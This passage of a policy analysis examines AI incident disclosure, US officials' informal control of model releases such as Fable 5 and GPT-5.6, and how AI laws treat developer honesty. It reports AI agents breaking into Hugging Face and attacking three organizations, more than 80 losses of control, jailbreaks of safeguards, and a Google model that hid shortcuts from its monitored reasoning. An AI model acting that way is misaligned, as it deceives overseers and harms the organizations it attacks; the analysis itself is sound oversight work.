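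*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether European law covers the incidents, because they happened during research. An official elsewhere could reasonably ask to see the companies' replies once the Commission has finished with them. Counting the inquiries themselves against either company would be a mistake, since they are only requests for information.

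### Why the more open company looks worse

The table lists the main items in both files, with the strength of the evidence and the way each came to light.

| Item | Status in early December 2026 | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| Chief executive not candid with the board | Alleged | Former directors |
| Exit agreements restricting criticism | Admitted; illegality alleged | A journalist |
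| Break-in at Hugging Face | Admitted; details found by outsiders | Hugging Face detected it |
| Agents on OpenAI's own research computers | Admitted | OpenAI |
| More than 80 losses of control | Admitted to California, according to the state | OpenAI, during the state's investigation |
| Misleading assurances, ignored or missed warnings, and poor answers to subpoenas | Alleged; OpenAI says it cooperated | California |
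| **Anthropic** | | |
| Agents attacked three organizations | Admitted | Anthropic |
| Eleven-month gap in its filters | Admitted | Anthropic |
| February conclusion on research risk poorly supported | Found by an outsider | METR |
| August report understated acceleration | Found by an outsider | METR |
| Policy threshold met | Admitted | Anthropic |

Anthropic voluntarily disclosed more of the entries in its file, and METR could find the others largely because the company published risk reports for it to criticize. OpenAI also deserves some credit for letting METR investigate the Hugging Face attack from inside the company. A developer that published no risk reports and admitted no evaluators would have avoided most of these entries, and a hurried official might mistake its nearly empty file for a good record.

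The number of incidents a company discloses depends on how many it has, how hard it looks for them and how many it chooses to report. Only the first is a reason to think its models are dangerous. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the August revelations alarming but thought slightly better of Anthropic after reading them, because it hadn't needed to disclose them and he had expected mistakes at least as bad. He said this held only if the company had not silently left out the worst.

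Google also disclosed a training error in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a training run in which a penalty meant for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, the notes it produces while working through a problem. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent, so the fall did not show that it was taking fewer. Google was warning other developers about a mistake that anyone outside the company was unlikely to have discovered. A regulator that only counted training errors would count one against Google and none against a competitor that had made the same mistake and kept quiet.

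Google's result also suggests that such a regulator might encourage companies to hide problems. The penalty reduced open discussion of shortcuts and made hidden shortcuts more common. Companies are not language models, but if every admission makes a license harder to get, the lawyers who warn against ambitious promises will also warn against recording faults, and perhaps against running the tests that would find them.

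Forgiving every fault a company reports would create the opposite problem, because a developer could get credit for disclosing twenty small faults while concealing the one that mattered. Prompt reporting should count as evidence of candor, but it doesn't repair the fault. Anthropic's filters had a gap for eleven months, and an official judging the company's competence should ask why nobody had checked, whether or not the company later reported the gap.

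Inspectors can tell whether a company with many reported incidents is open or merely accident-prone by finding some incidents independently and checking how many the company had already reported. Suppose they search a random sample of logs from two developers and find ten serious incidents at each. The first developer has reported 18 incidents, including nine of those ten, which suggests that it reports about 90 per cent of its incidents and has probably had about 20. The second has reported six, including two of the ten found in its logs, which suggests that it reports about 20 per cent and has probably had about 30. Judged by reported incidents alone, the second developer looks three times as safe, although it has probably had more incidents and left most of them unreported.

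Ten incidents would give only a rough estimate, and the method fails if the company can steer inspectors toward what it has already disclosed. Inspectors would have to choose the dates and logs themselves, which METR's investigators could not fully do at OpenAI in August.

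## US government decisions on AI model releases in 2026

No federal law requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model, but in the summer of 2026 federal officials in effect decided when the public could use two of the most capable models. Their use of an export rule led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for 19 days, and they persuaded OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days. The officials published very little about their reasons, so it is hard to tell how much they were judging the models and how much they were judging the companies.

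### The June order on voluntary reviews

In April Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Officials grew worried, and on June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing such models. He had postponed a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The rejected May draft would have given the government access to a new model for up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days.

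The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" got it, and officials would help choose those partners.

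The order does not tell reviewers to consider a developer's honesty or record. It states that nothing in the section on reviews authorizes a mandatory license, but that limit covers only that section, and the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. It creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thought the reviewers had been unfair could not sue under it.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

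Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. On June 12, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, restricting exports of both models. Anthropic could no longer give any foreign national access to either model without a license, even inside the United States, and the ban covered its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

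Lutnick cited laws that allow export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters under that Act, mostly about computer chips for China, but had never sent one this broad.

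If Lutnick relied on the Act, Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order, because the Act exempts the department's export decisions from ordinary court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic's main options would have been to appeal to a senior official in the same department or to claim that the order was unconstitutional. It complied and negotiated.

The letter gave no reason for the restrictions. An unnamed official gave reasons in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of June 12, saying that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos (get around its safeguards) and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

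Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak of Fable. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including some of its own weaker ones and two from OpenAI, and all eight could do it.

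Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The result also doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and that only the safeguards kept Fable's users from having the same abilities. An official who learned of one bypass within three days of the release had reason to fear a worse one. A short pause was defensible on those grounds, and Lutnick could have stated them in the letter.

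On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. Lutnick withdrew all the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several conditions.

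In public, Lutnick was briefer. He referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented, meaning the risk that they would end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Gizmodo describes as the government's main AI testing unit, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, so if Anthropic reported its view accurately, the department's experts thought highly of the safeguards in place when he sent the letter.

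### GPT-5.6 and the permission that officially didn't exist

The Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers first, but used no formal legal power against the company. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy raised concerns about the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hackers or hostile governments could use the model.

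OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company "shared" the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers needed government clearance, and that OpenAI described the process as sending names and getting feedback. Nobody published the criteria for clearing a customer.

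OpenAI judged that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. The model had found flaws in two web browsers but had not produced a complete working attack without help. The company said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, but that it was cooperating because doing so seemed the best way to release the model broadly within weeks.

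CAISI did more testing while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on July 8, reported that a source had said the day before that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. A White House official denied that there had been any approval, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models. By that account, the government had made no decision that OpenAI could appeal.

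The official was right about the law, since OpenAI could have released the model on June 26 without breaking any rule. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's best model off the market. Lutnick had also used the word "approve", which the White House avoided. After lifting the export restrictions, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

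Later in July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which organizations could get early access to future models, a choice developers used to make. A White House official again said the administration did not approve releases, according to a reprint of the CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

### Licensing without a licensing law

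Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, disagrees with the White House. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that officials now set the standards a model must meet and decide who gets it early and when the public can have it, although Congress never explicitly gave them that power. He believes these steps together create a licensing system, even though no single step does. He considers the reviews voluntary in name only because he sees the export restrictions on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

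Some critics on the right agree. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

Conner's argument applies differently to the two episodes. The Fable letter required a license in the strict sense, since giving even one foreign user access without one would have been illegal. His point about Congress is weaker there because Lutnick cited existing export laws. A better objection is that Congress wrote those laws to keep technology away from foreign adversaries, but applying them in this case also cut off American customers.

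No law required OpenAI to change its launch of GPT-5.6, so Conner has to show that OpenAI felt it couldn't refuse. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly good. OpenAI had planned an open launch, changed the plan at the government's request two weeks after the action against Anthropic, and said publicly that it disliked the arrangement.

Conner also worries about what a president could do with this power in secret. He suggests that officials could give the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, early access to a new model before an election. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, and he concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, but only if the government discloses its actions and the courts can review them.

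### Did Anthropic get worse treatment?

Mike Sexton of Third Way, a center-left think tank, thinks the companies' relations with the administration may have affected the outcome. Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch* that officials acted against Fable 5 after a tip from another company, not after a systematic evaluation, and that the officials who received the tip had not taken part in the earlier safety tests. He argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and got a very different response. The administration and Anthropic were already in court over the Department of War's decision in February to designate the company a supply chain risk.

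The comparison with GPT-5.5 is not very strong. Sexton's source for it is a blog post about which model is better at programming, and a jailbreak of Fable 5 could in principle have exposed hacking abilities that GPT-5.5 did not have.

GPT-5.6 is a closer match because it worried officials for the same reason in the same month, and OpenAI reported that it was competitive with Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview on a hacking benchmark. Yet Anthropic got a legal order with penalties and had to cut off every customer, while OpenAI got a request and kept about 20 customers. The official who spoke to Axios gave an innocent explanation for the difference, saying that Anthropic had refused to pause and the government then used the power it had. OpenAI agreed when asked, so it never faced an order.

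That would be a fair reason to treat the companies differently if officials had told Anthropic what worried them before it refused. The public doesn't know whether they did, or who made the request and when. Anthropic says it had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, so it had not kept the model from officials. The restrictions on OpenAI, and the fairly quick end to those on Anthropic, are evidence against a simple vendetta, but officials might still have phoned a friendlier company instead of sending it a letter.

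### Speed and secrecy

The best argument for informal review is its speed. Officials restricted Fable 5 three days after its release and settled the matter in under three weeks. Sexton wants mandatory reviews, but he admits that developers release new models every few months while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. He also considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing.

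There are also good reasons for some secrecy, since a detailed account of a jailbreak would help people use it and developers could tune their models to pass a published test. According to Axios, the White House adviser David Sacks had kept formal licensing out of the June order because he feared that the biggest companies would end up controlling the regulator.

But officials kept much more secret than these reasons can justify. They could withhold the details of a jailbreak and still publish who makes the decision, what criteria they use, how long a restriction lasts and how a company can contest it. Officials can also act quickly without secrecy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept Three Mile Island Unit 1 shut while it held hearings, and a deadline could have kept the hearings short.

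The White House announced on August 3 that its voluntary AI framework was complete but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Its staff went over the document with companies the next day, and it planned to share the details only with participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the reviews would not cover open models, which anyone can download and which governments cannot recall.

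In September more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. If only the largest companies know the rules, they have much the same advantage that Sacks had wanted to deny them. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

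### Trustworthy or loyal?

Lutnick lifted the export restrictions partly because of Anthropic's promises, so he must have thought it likely to keep them, which is close to a judgment of character. Regulators may reasonably value cooperation, and Finkelstein included it among his six norms for a casino. But for an AI developer, cooperation could mean reporting jailbreaks promptly or accepting the Department of War's terms in a contract dispute. Lutnick wrote that the work on Fable 5 was meant to "ensure alignment across the US Government", which could describe either.

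Sacks publicly blamed Anthropic for the extra scrutiny. He said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). A warning like that is a good reason to examine the model, but a regulator should not discourage such candor. A regulator with published criteria could restrict the model and still count the warning in the company's favor.

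Published criteria would also let outsiders check for favoritism. Suppose developers had to report a serious jailbreak within 48 hours. If two companies both took a week and officials penalized only one, anyone could see the difference and ask for an explanation. Without such a rule, when officials decide against a company that is both uncooperative and out of favor, outsiders can't tell which was the reason. The FCC chairman's threats to ABC's stations raise the same doubt.

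The government published no findings about the conduct of Anthropic or OpenAI, which limits what a later regulator can learn from these episodes. A regulator should not treat the June 12 letter as a finding of misconduct by Anthropic or the July release as a finding that OpenAI is trustworthy.

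## What AI laws and bills ask about a developer's honesty and record

In the summer of 2026, federal officials held back two AI models without publishing any rules on how a developer's conduct would count. Legislators had already written some such rules. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, the European Union has its AI Act, and members of Congress have proposed at least three serious bills. Most of these texts punish certain lies, hold developers to safety policies they write themselves, and require them to produce a lot of evidence about their own behavior. But none of the laws makes a good record a condition of releasing a model, and the bills mostly don't either.

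### The laws and the main federal bill

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and take in more than $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, groups both laws with Illinois's law because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California acted first, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state carries out its law will affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad.

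The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill went to committee on July 23. This Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass by then.

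| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Fines possible since August 2, 2026 | Bill in committee |
| False statements | Banned if materially false or misleading | Banned | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission | Banned if made knowingly in a model report |
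| Developer must follow its own framework | Yes | Yes | Only through a voluntary code | Yes |
| Highest fine for breaking these rules | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |
| Bad record as a ground for blocking a model | No | No | Not listed | Not listed |

New York is the only one of the four to set a higher maximum fine for repeat offenders. A company with past violations there can be fined three times as much, but it can't lose its right to operate because of them.

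### Lying and leaving things out

California has the broadest ban on misleading statements. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its models or about how it manages them. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. The ban isn't limited to official filings, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. It doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

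To qualify for that exception, a company must have made its statement both in good faith and on reasonable grounds. METR thought Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's research was speeding up. If California challenged a report like that, the exception would protect the company if its researchers believed what they wrote and had measured the speed-up sensibly, but not if they believed it while ignoring obvious evidence. The state would need the company's internal messages to tell which had happened.

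The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower. In the report it publishes with each new model, a developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression". The second phrase covers lack of candor as well as misrepresentation, so a company that published only its good test results could break the rule without writing a false sentence. A careless error would be legal, because the ban applies only if the company knows it is misleading people. The bill adds a good-faith exception much like California's, but it would excuse almost nothing more, since a company can hardly act in good faith when it knows that its statement is wrong.

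This ban also would not apply to what a developer tells its auditor or the newspapers. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, so a deliberately false incident report would still be illegal.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. The Act has no good-faith exception here, but an honest company that took reasonable care has not been negligent, so the standard is close to California's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on complete and accurate information is stricter than any of these, because a reactor licensee can break it by honest mistake.

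The fines differ far more than the standards. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, while one false statement in California could cost it at most $1 million. The FRONTIER Act treats each day of a continuing violation as a new violation. If a court decided that a false report kept misleading people as long as it stayed online, 100 days would bring the fine to $100 million.

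### Promises a company can rewrite

California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all require a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The state or federal government can fine a developer that doesn't, so a company can't avoid complying with its published framework by calling it voluntary.

The EU reaches a similar result through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a framework, carry it out, and promote a "healthy risk culture". That last commitment is the closest any of these documents comes to the nuclear commissioners' interest in a licensee's attitude to safety. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But when the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the company's commitments under the code. The AI Act doesn't specify whether breaking a commitment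 should raise the fine or keeping one should lower it.

A developer chooses most of the wording of its own framework and can include escape clauses such as "may consider", which weaken the framework even if it is binding. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having an under secretary of commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, whereas California left the developer to decide how much risk is too much.

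The developer can also change the framework. California's law and the FRONTIER Act require the developer to publish a justification for an important change, but allow it 30 days after the change to do this. If either rule had applied when Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before releasing Claude Opus 4, its explanation would have been due three weeks after the release. Anthropic announced its change openly, but a company that wanted to hide a weakened standard could use the delay. Requiring notice before the change would be a simple fix.

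### Audits and incident reports

The FRONTIER Act would create part of the missing record of which promises developers have kept. Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework. The auditor would describe each important departure from the framework and the developer's reasons for it, and assess whether the managers responsible for the framework had enough power to enforce it. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

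The July text is inconsistent about whether the under secretary would see the full audit. One clause provides only a redacted copy, while another requires any developer that redacts a publication to send the under secretary the full version. The second clause should prevail, because officials who could read only a redacted audit would be no better informed than the public was by METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

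Frontier developers may undergo safety audits before any federal law requires them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

Incident reports make up the other part of the record. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that companies must give employees a confidential way to raise safety concerns and may not retaliate against them. Employees' reports are valuable for judging a company's honesty, as at Three Mile Island, where an employee described the falsified leak tests.

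But California's definition of an incident leaves out much of what an official would want to know. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws require actual harm, while an early draft of the federal bill did not. In California, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so the company might not have had to report the attack as a loss of control, though it might have had to report it under a different heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

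Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, any loss of control of a frontier model would count as an incident, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it. The developer would have to include a date, explain why the incident was critical and state whether it involved internal use. California says OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control. If the bill had been law, the government could have had a dated report on each of them.

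The public would still not see individual incident reports, because California and the federal bill both provide for annual reports that combine incidents and keep them anonymous. That protects trade secrets and makes companies less afraid to report, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats similar companies alike. California's emergency office, New York's financial regulator and the European Commission would also each collect different parts of the record, so no single agency would have all of it. The FCC had a similar problem with General Tire's bribery, which another agency was investigating. The FRONTIER Act would help by letting state attorneys general receive the federal incident reports.

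### Licenses for the inspectors

The FRONTIER Act's test of honesty and past conduct applies to inspectors rather than developers. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization, a firm licensed by the Department of Commerce. To get its license, the firm would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing developers' safety.

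The department would have to revoke the license if:

- the firm's plan turned out to be materially misleading or inaccurate
- the firm departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work
- the firm was no longer independent
- its methods had become obsolete
- models it had verified proved insufficiently safe

The firm could overcome the last of these by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to carry out.

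The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the recommendation. The firm would give its opinion on whether this was enough, and the government would receive that opinion in a report. But the bill's verification rules do not expressly require the developer to carry out the fix. Because the developer has no license, the penalty for ignoring its own framework is a fine, whereas a verifier can lose its business for ignoring its own plan.

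Verifiers would still collect useful evidence of candor. If a verifier found that a developer's earlier report to the government contained something materially misleading or no longer accurate, the verifier would have seven days to say so in a new report. The FRONTIER Act would therefore depart from the FCC's approach with RKO, which left such corrections to the company.

The bill would require large developers themselves to register before training or running a frontier model, by filing a statement of their names, addresses and owners and paying a fee. The *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a license so broadly that this registration might count as one, but the under secretary would have no power to refuse a complete filing. The form has no questions about false statements, past violations or broken promises.

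Even the ownership question is limited. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or did in the past five years, but a publicly traded one need only name an owner of 50 per cent or more. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to sell shares to the public. After that, an investor could hold 24 per cent of either company, the same share that WOKO hid from the FCC, without appearing on the form. The fine for a false filing would be $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year.

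### Blocking a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could order a stop to a model only if it found that the model's development, release or internal use presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary of commerce would have to give the facts and reasons in writing and state what would end the order. This is much fairer than the unexplained letter that restricted Fable 5. The bill also provides ways to set aside, limit or suspend an order.

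A developer's dishonesty would not be enough for an emergency order, though it could matter indirectly. If a company asked to keep running a dangerous model on the grounds that its safeguards worked, an official who had caught it misreporting earlier safeguards would have good reason to doubt the claim. The official could also order an extra assessment to check whether the company had made the corrections its verifier recommended. A poor record could bring a company more scrutiny, but it would not make it ineligible to build models.

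The EU's power to restrict or withdraw a model is worded more loosely. The Commission can use it where "necessary and appropriate". The AI Act doesn't list a company's history among the reasons, but a company's repeated failure to answer questions might influence the Commission's judgment.

LawAI, a legal research institute, thought Congress should not pass the early federal draft as written, but that a similar bill would be an excellent first step if it overrode fewer state laws and gave the federal government somewhat stronger powers. In November, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three main bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

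Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). The bill would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model, and it relies on independent verifiers to examine the models. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write into law the Trump administration's current practice, which Conner calls de facto licensing.

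An approval of this kind is like the FAA's certificate for an aircraft design, which doesn't cover whether a company is fit to run an airline. None of the features Hashim and colleagues list for the MONITOR Act tests the company's record. But anyone who approves a model based on its developer's evidence has to decide how far to believe that evidence. If the law doesn't specify how officials should use a company's past conduct, they will probably use it anyway, without explaining how.

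The SAFE AI Act, which exists only as a discussion draft, would rely less on the company's word. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the secretary of commerce could block those that seemed too dangerous. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the three sponsors, said that under the bill Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

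Evaluators working inside a company would notice much that outsiders miss, but they would still need staff to tell them which models exist, which logs are complete and what happened last month. At Three Mile Island, a federal inspector's warning about the leak tests changed nothing. Embedded evaluators would also have to wait, because most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months.

### Proposals to judge the company

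Proposals to license AI developers predate most of these bills. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to "take that license away". That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing developers on the condition that they maintain programs for risk management, testing and incident reporting.

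*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how the politics changed after that. Federal officials became more worried about overregulation and opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI, while supporters of regulation increasingly agreed on safety frameworks as the main tool. Framework requirements are easier to pass because they let companies choose their own methods, but they replaced a judgment about whether a company should be in the business with a check on whether it followed its own policy.

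*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, considered licenses for releasing the most dangerous models and possibly for training them. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would require licenses for training powerful models. An official deciding whether to grant a training license has to judge mainly the company, because there is no finished model to test. The official can examine the training plan, the security of the computers and the skill of the staff. Beyond that, the best evidence is how the company handled its earlier models.

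In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues propose requiring a developer to show that its work keeps certain risks below limits set by the regulator. Some of the evidence would be technical, covering the model's behavior, internal workings and training. The rest would cover the organization, including its information security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency. Because the developer would bear the burden of proof, missing records would count against it. The paper offers these kinds of evidence as examples and doesn't explain how many past lies or broken promises should outweigh good test results.

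In 2024, a group of senators that included Angus King and Maggie Hassan proposed a new office within the Department of Commerce in a U.S. Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*. The bill died when that Congress ended, but all three of the current bills also include a specialized AI regulator in the department.

Campaigners now cite AI companies' conduct to argue for regulation. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate that leading AI companies had "broken the public trust time and again". They complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. But they asked for mandatory government standards and independent audits for everyone, and did not propose treating companies with worse records differently.

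There is a good argument for a uniform rule, since it doesn't require an official to decide whom to trust, and a company with a clean record can still make a dangerous model. But under a uniform audit, a company that has hidden half its incidents gets no more scrutiny than one that has reported them all.

### The case against licensing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2023 essay that licensing AI was neither feasible nor effective. They expected the cost of training a given model to keep falling, so that more people could build a dangerous one without permission. They also thought licensing would leave the public dependent on a few companies, and that a flaw in one company's model could then appear in thousands of products. They preferred to strengthen society's defenses.

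Dangerous models can be trained with less and less computing power, which is a serious problem for any law that identifies them by the amount used. The FRONTIER Act's July text makes the problem worse because it lets officials raise the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models could fall outside the law, and their makers would have no official record.

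The fear that licensing would protect large companies is partly about cost. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry objections to an "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements in the June draft. Current bills and laws deal with this by sparing smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act requires annual audits only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and these developers can afford an auditor. Small companies would struggle to pay for large technical submissions, but a duty not to deceive the regulator costs them very little.

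Big developers could also shape the rules to suit themselves. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Lobbying for a weaker law should make legislators skeptical of a company's advice. But a licensing official should not treat such lobbying as evidence of bad character, because a company would then feel it had to agree with its regulator to keep its license.

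Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to license. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can monitor users, repair a fault or switch the model off. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can do none of this for other people's copies, so a license that required monitoring after release would effectively ban publishing them. Revoking the license later would punish the developer but leave the downloaded copies in use.

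Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would apply to modified versions of a model as well as the original, unless the order says otherwise. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded a copy could keep using it. An American license would also have little effect on a Chinese company that published its model's weights abroad.

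Supporters of open models also make a more positive argument. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, answered *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023 with an essay that warned against restricting the development of powerful models. He thought restrictions would concentrate power in the companies and governments that still had access, and that regulators should focus on how people use AI. Open models also let outsiders check a developer's claims, which makes some lies easier to catch. If a company reports that its model refuses to help with a cyberattack, anyone who has downloaded the model can test that.

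Outsiders can test a model whose weights are published, but the weights don't show how many times the developer lost control of the model during testing, or which results the developer left out of its report. A false report also does more lasting harm, because nobody can recall the model after publication. A regulator would have less need to rely on an open developer's word about behavior that others can test, but more reason to insist on candor about the rest before publication.

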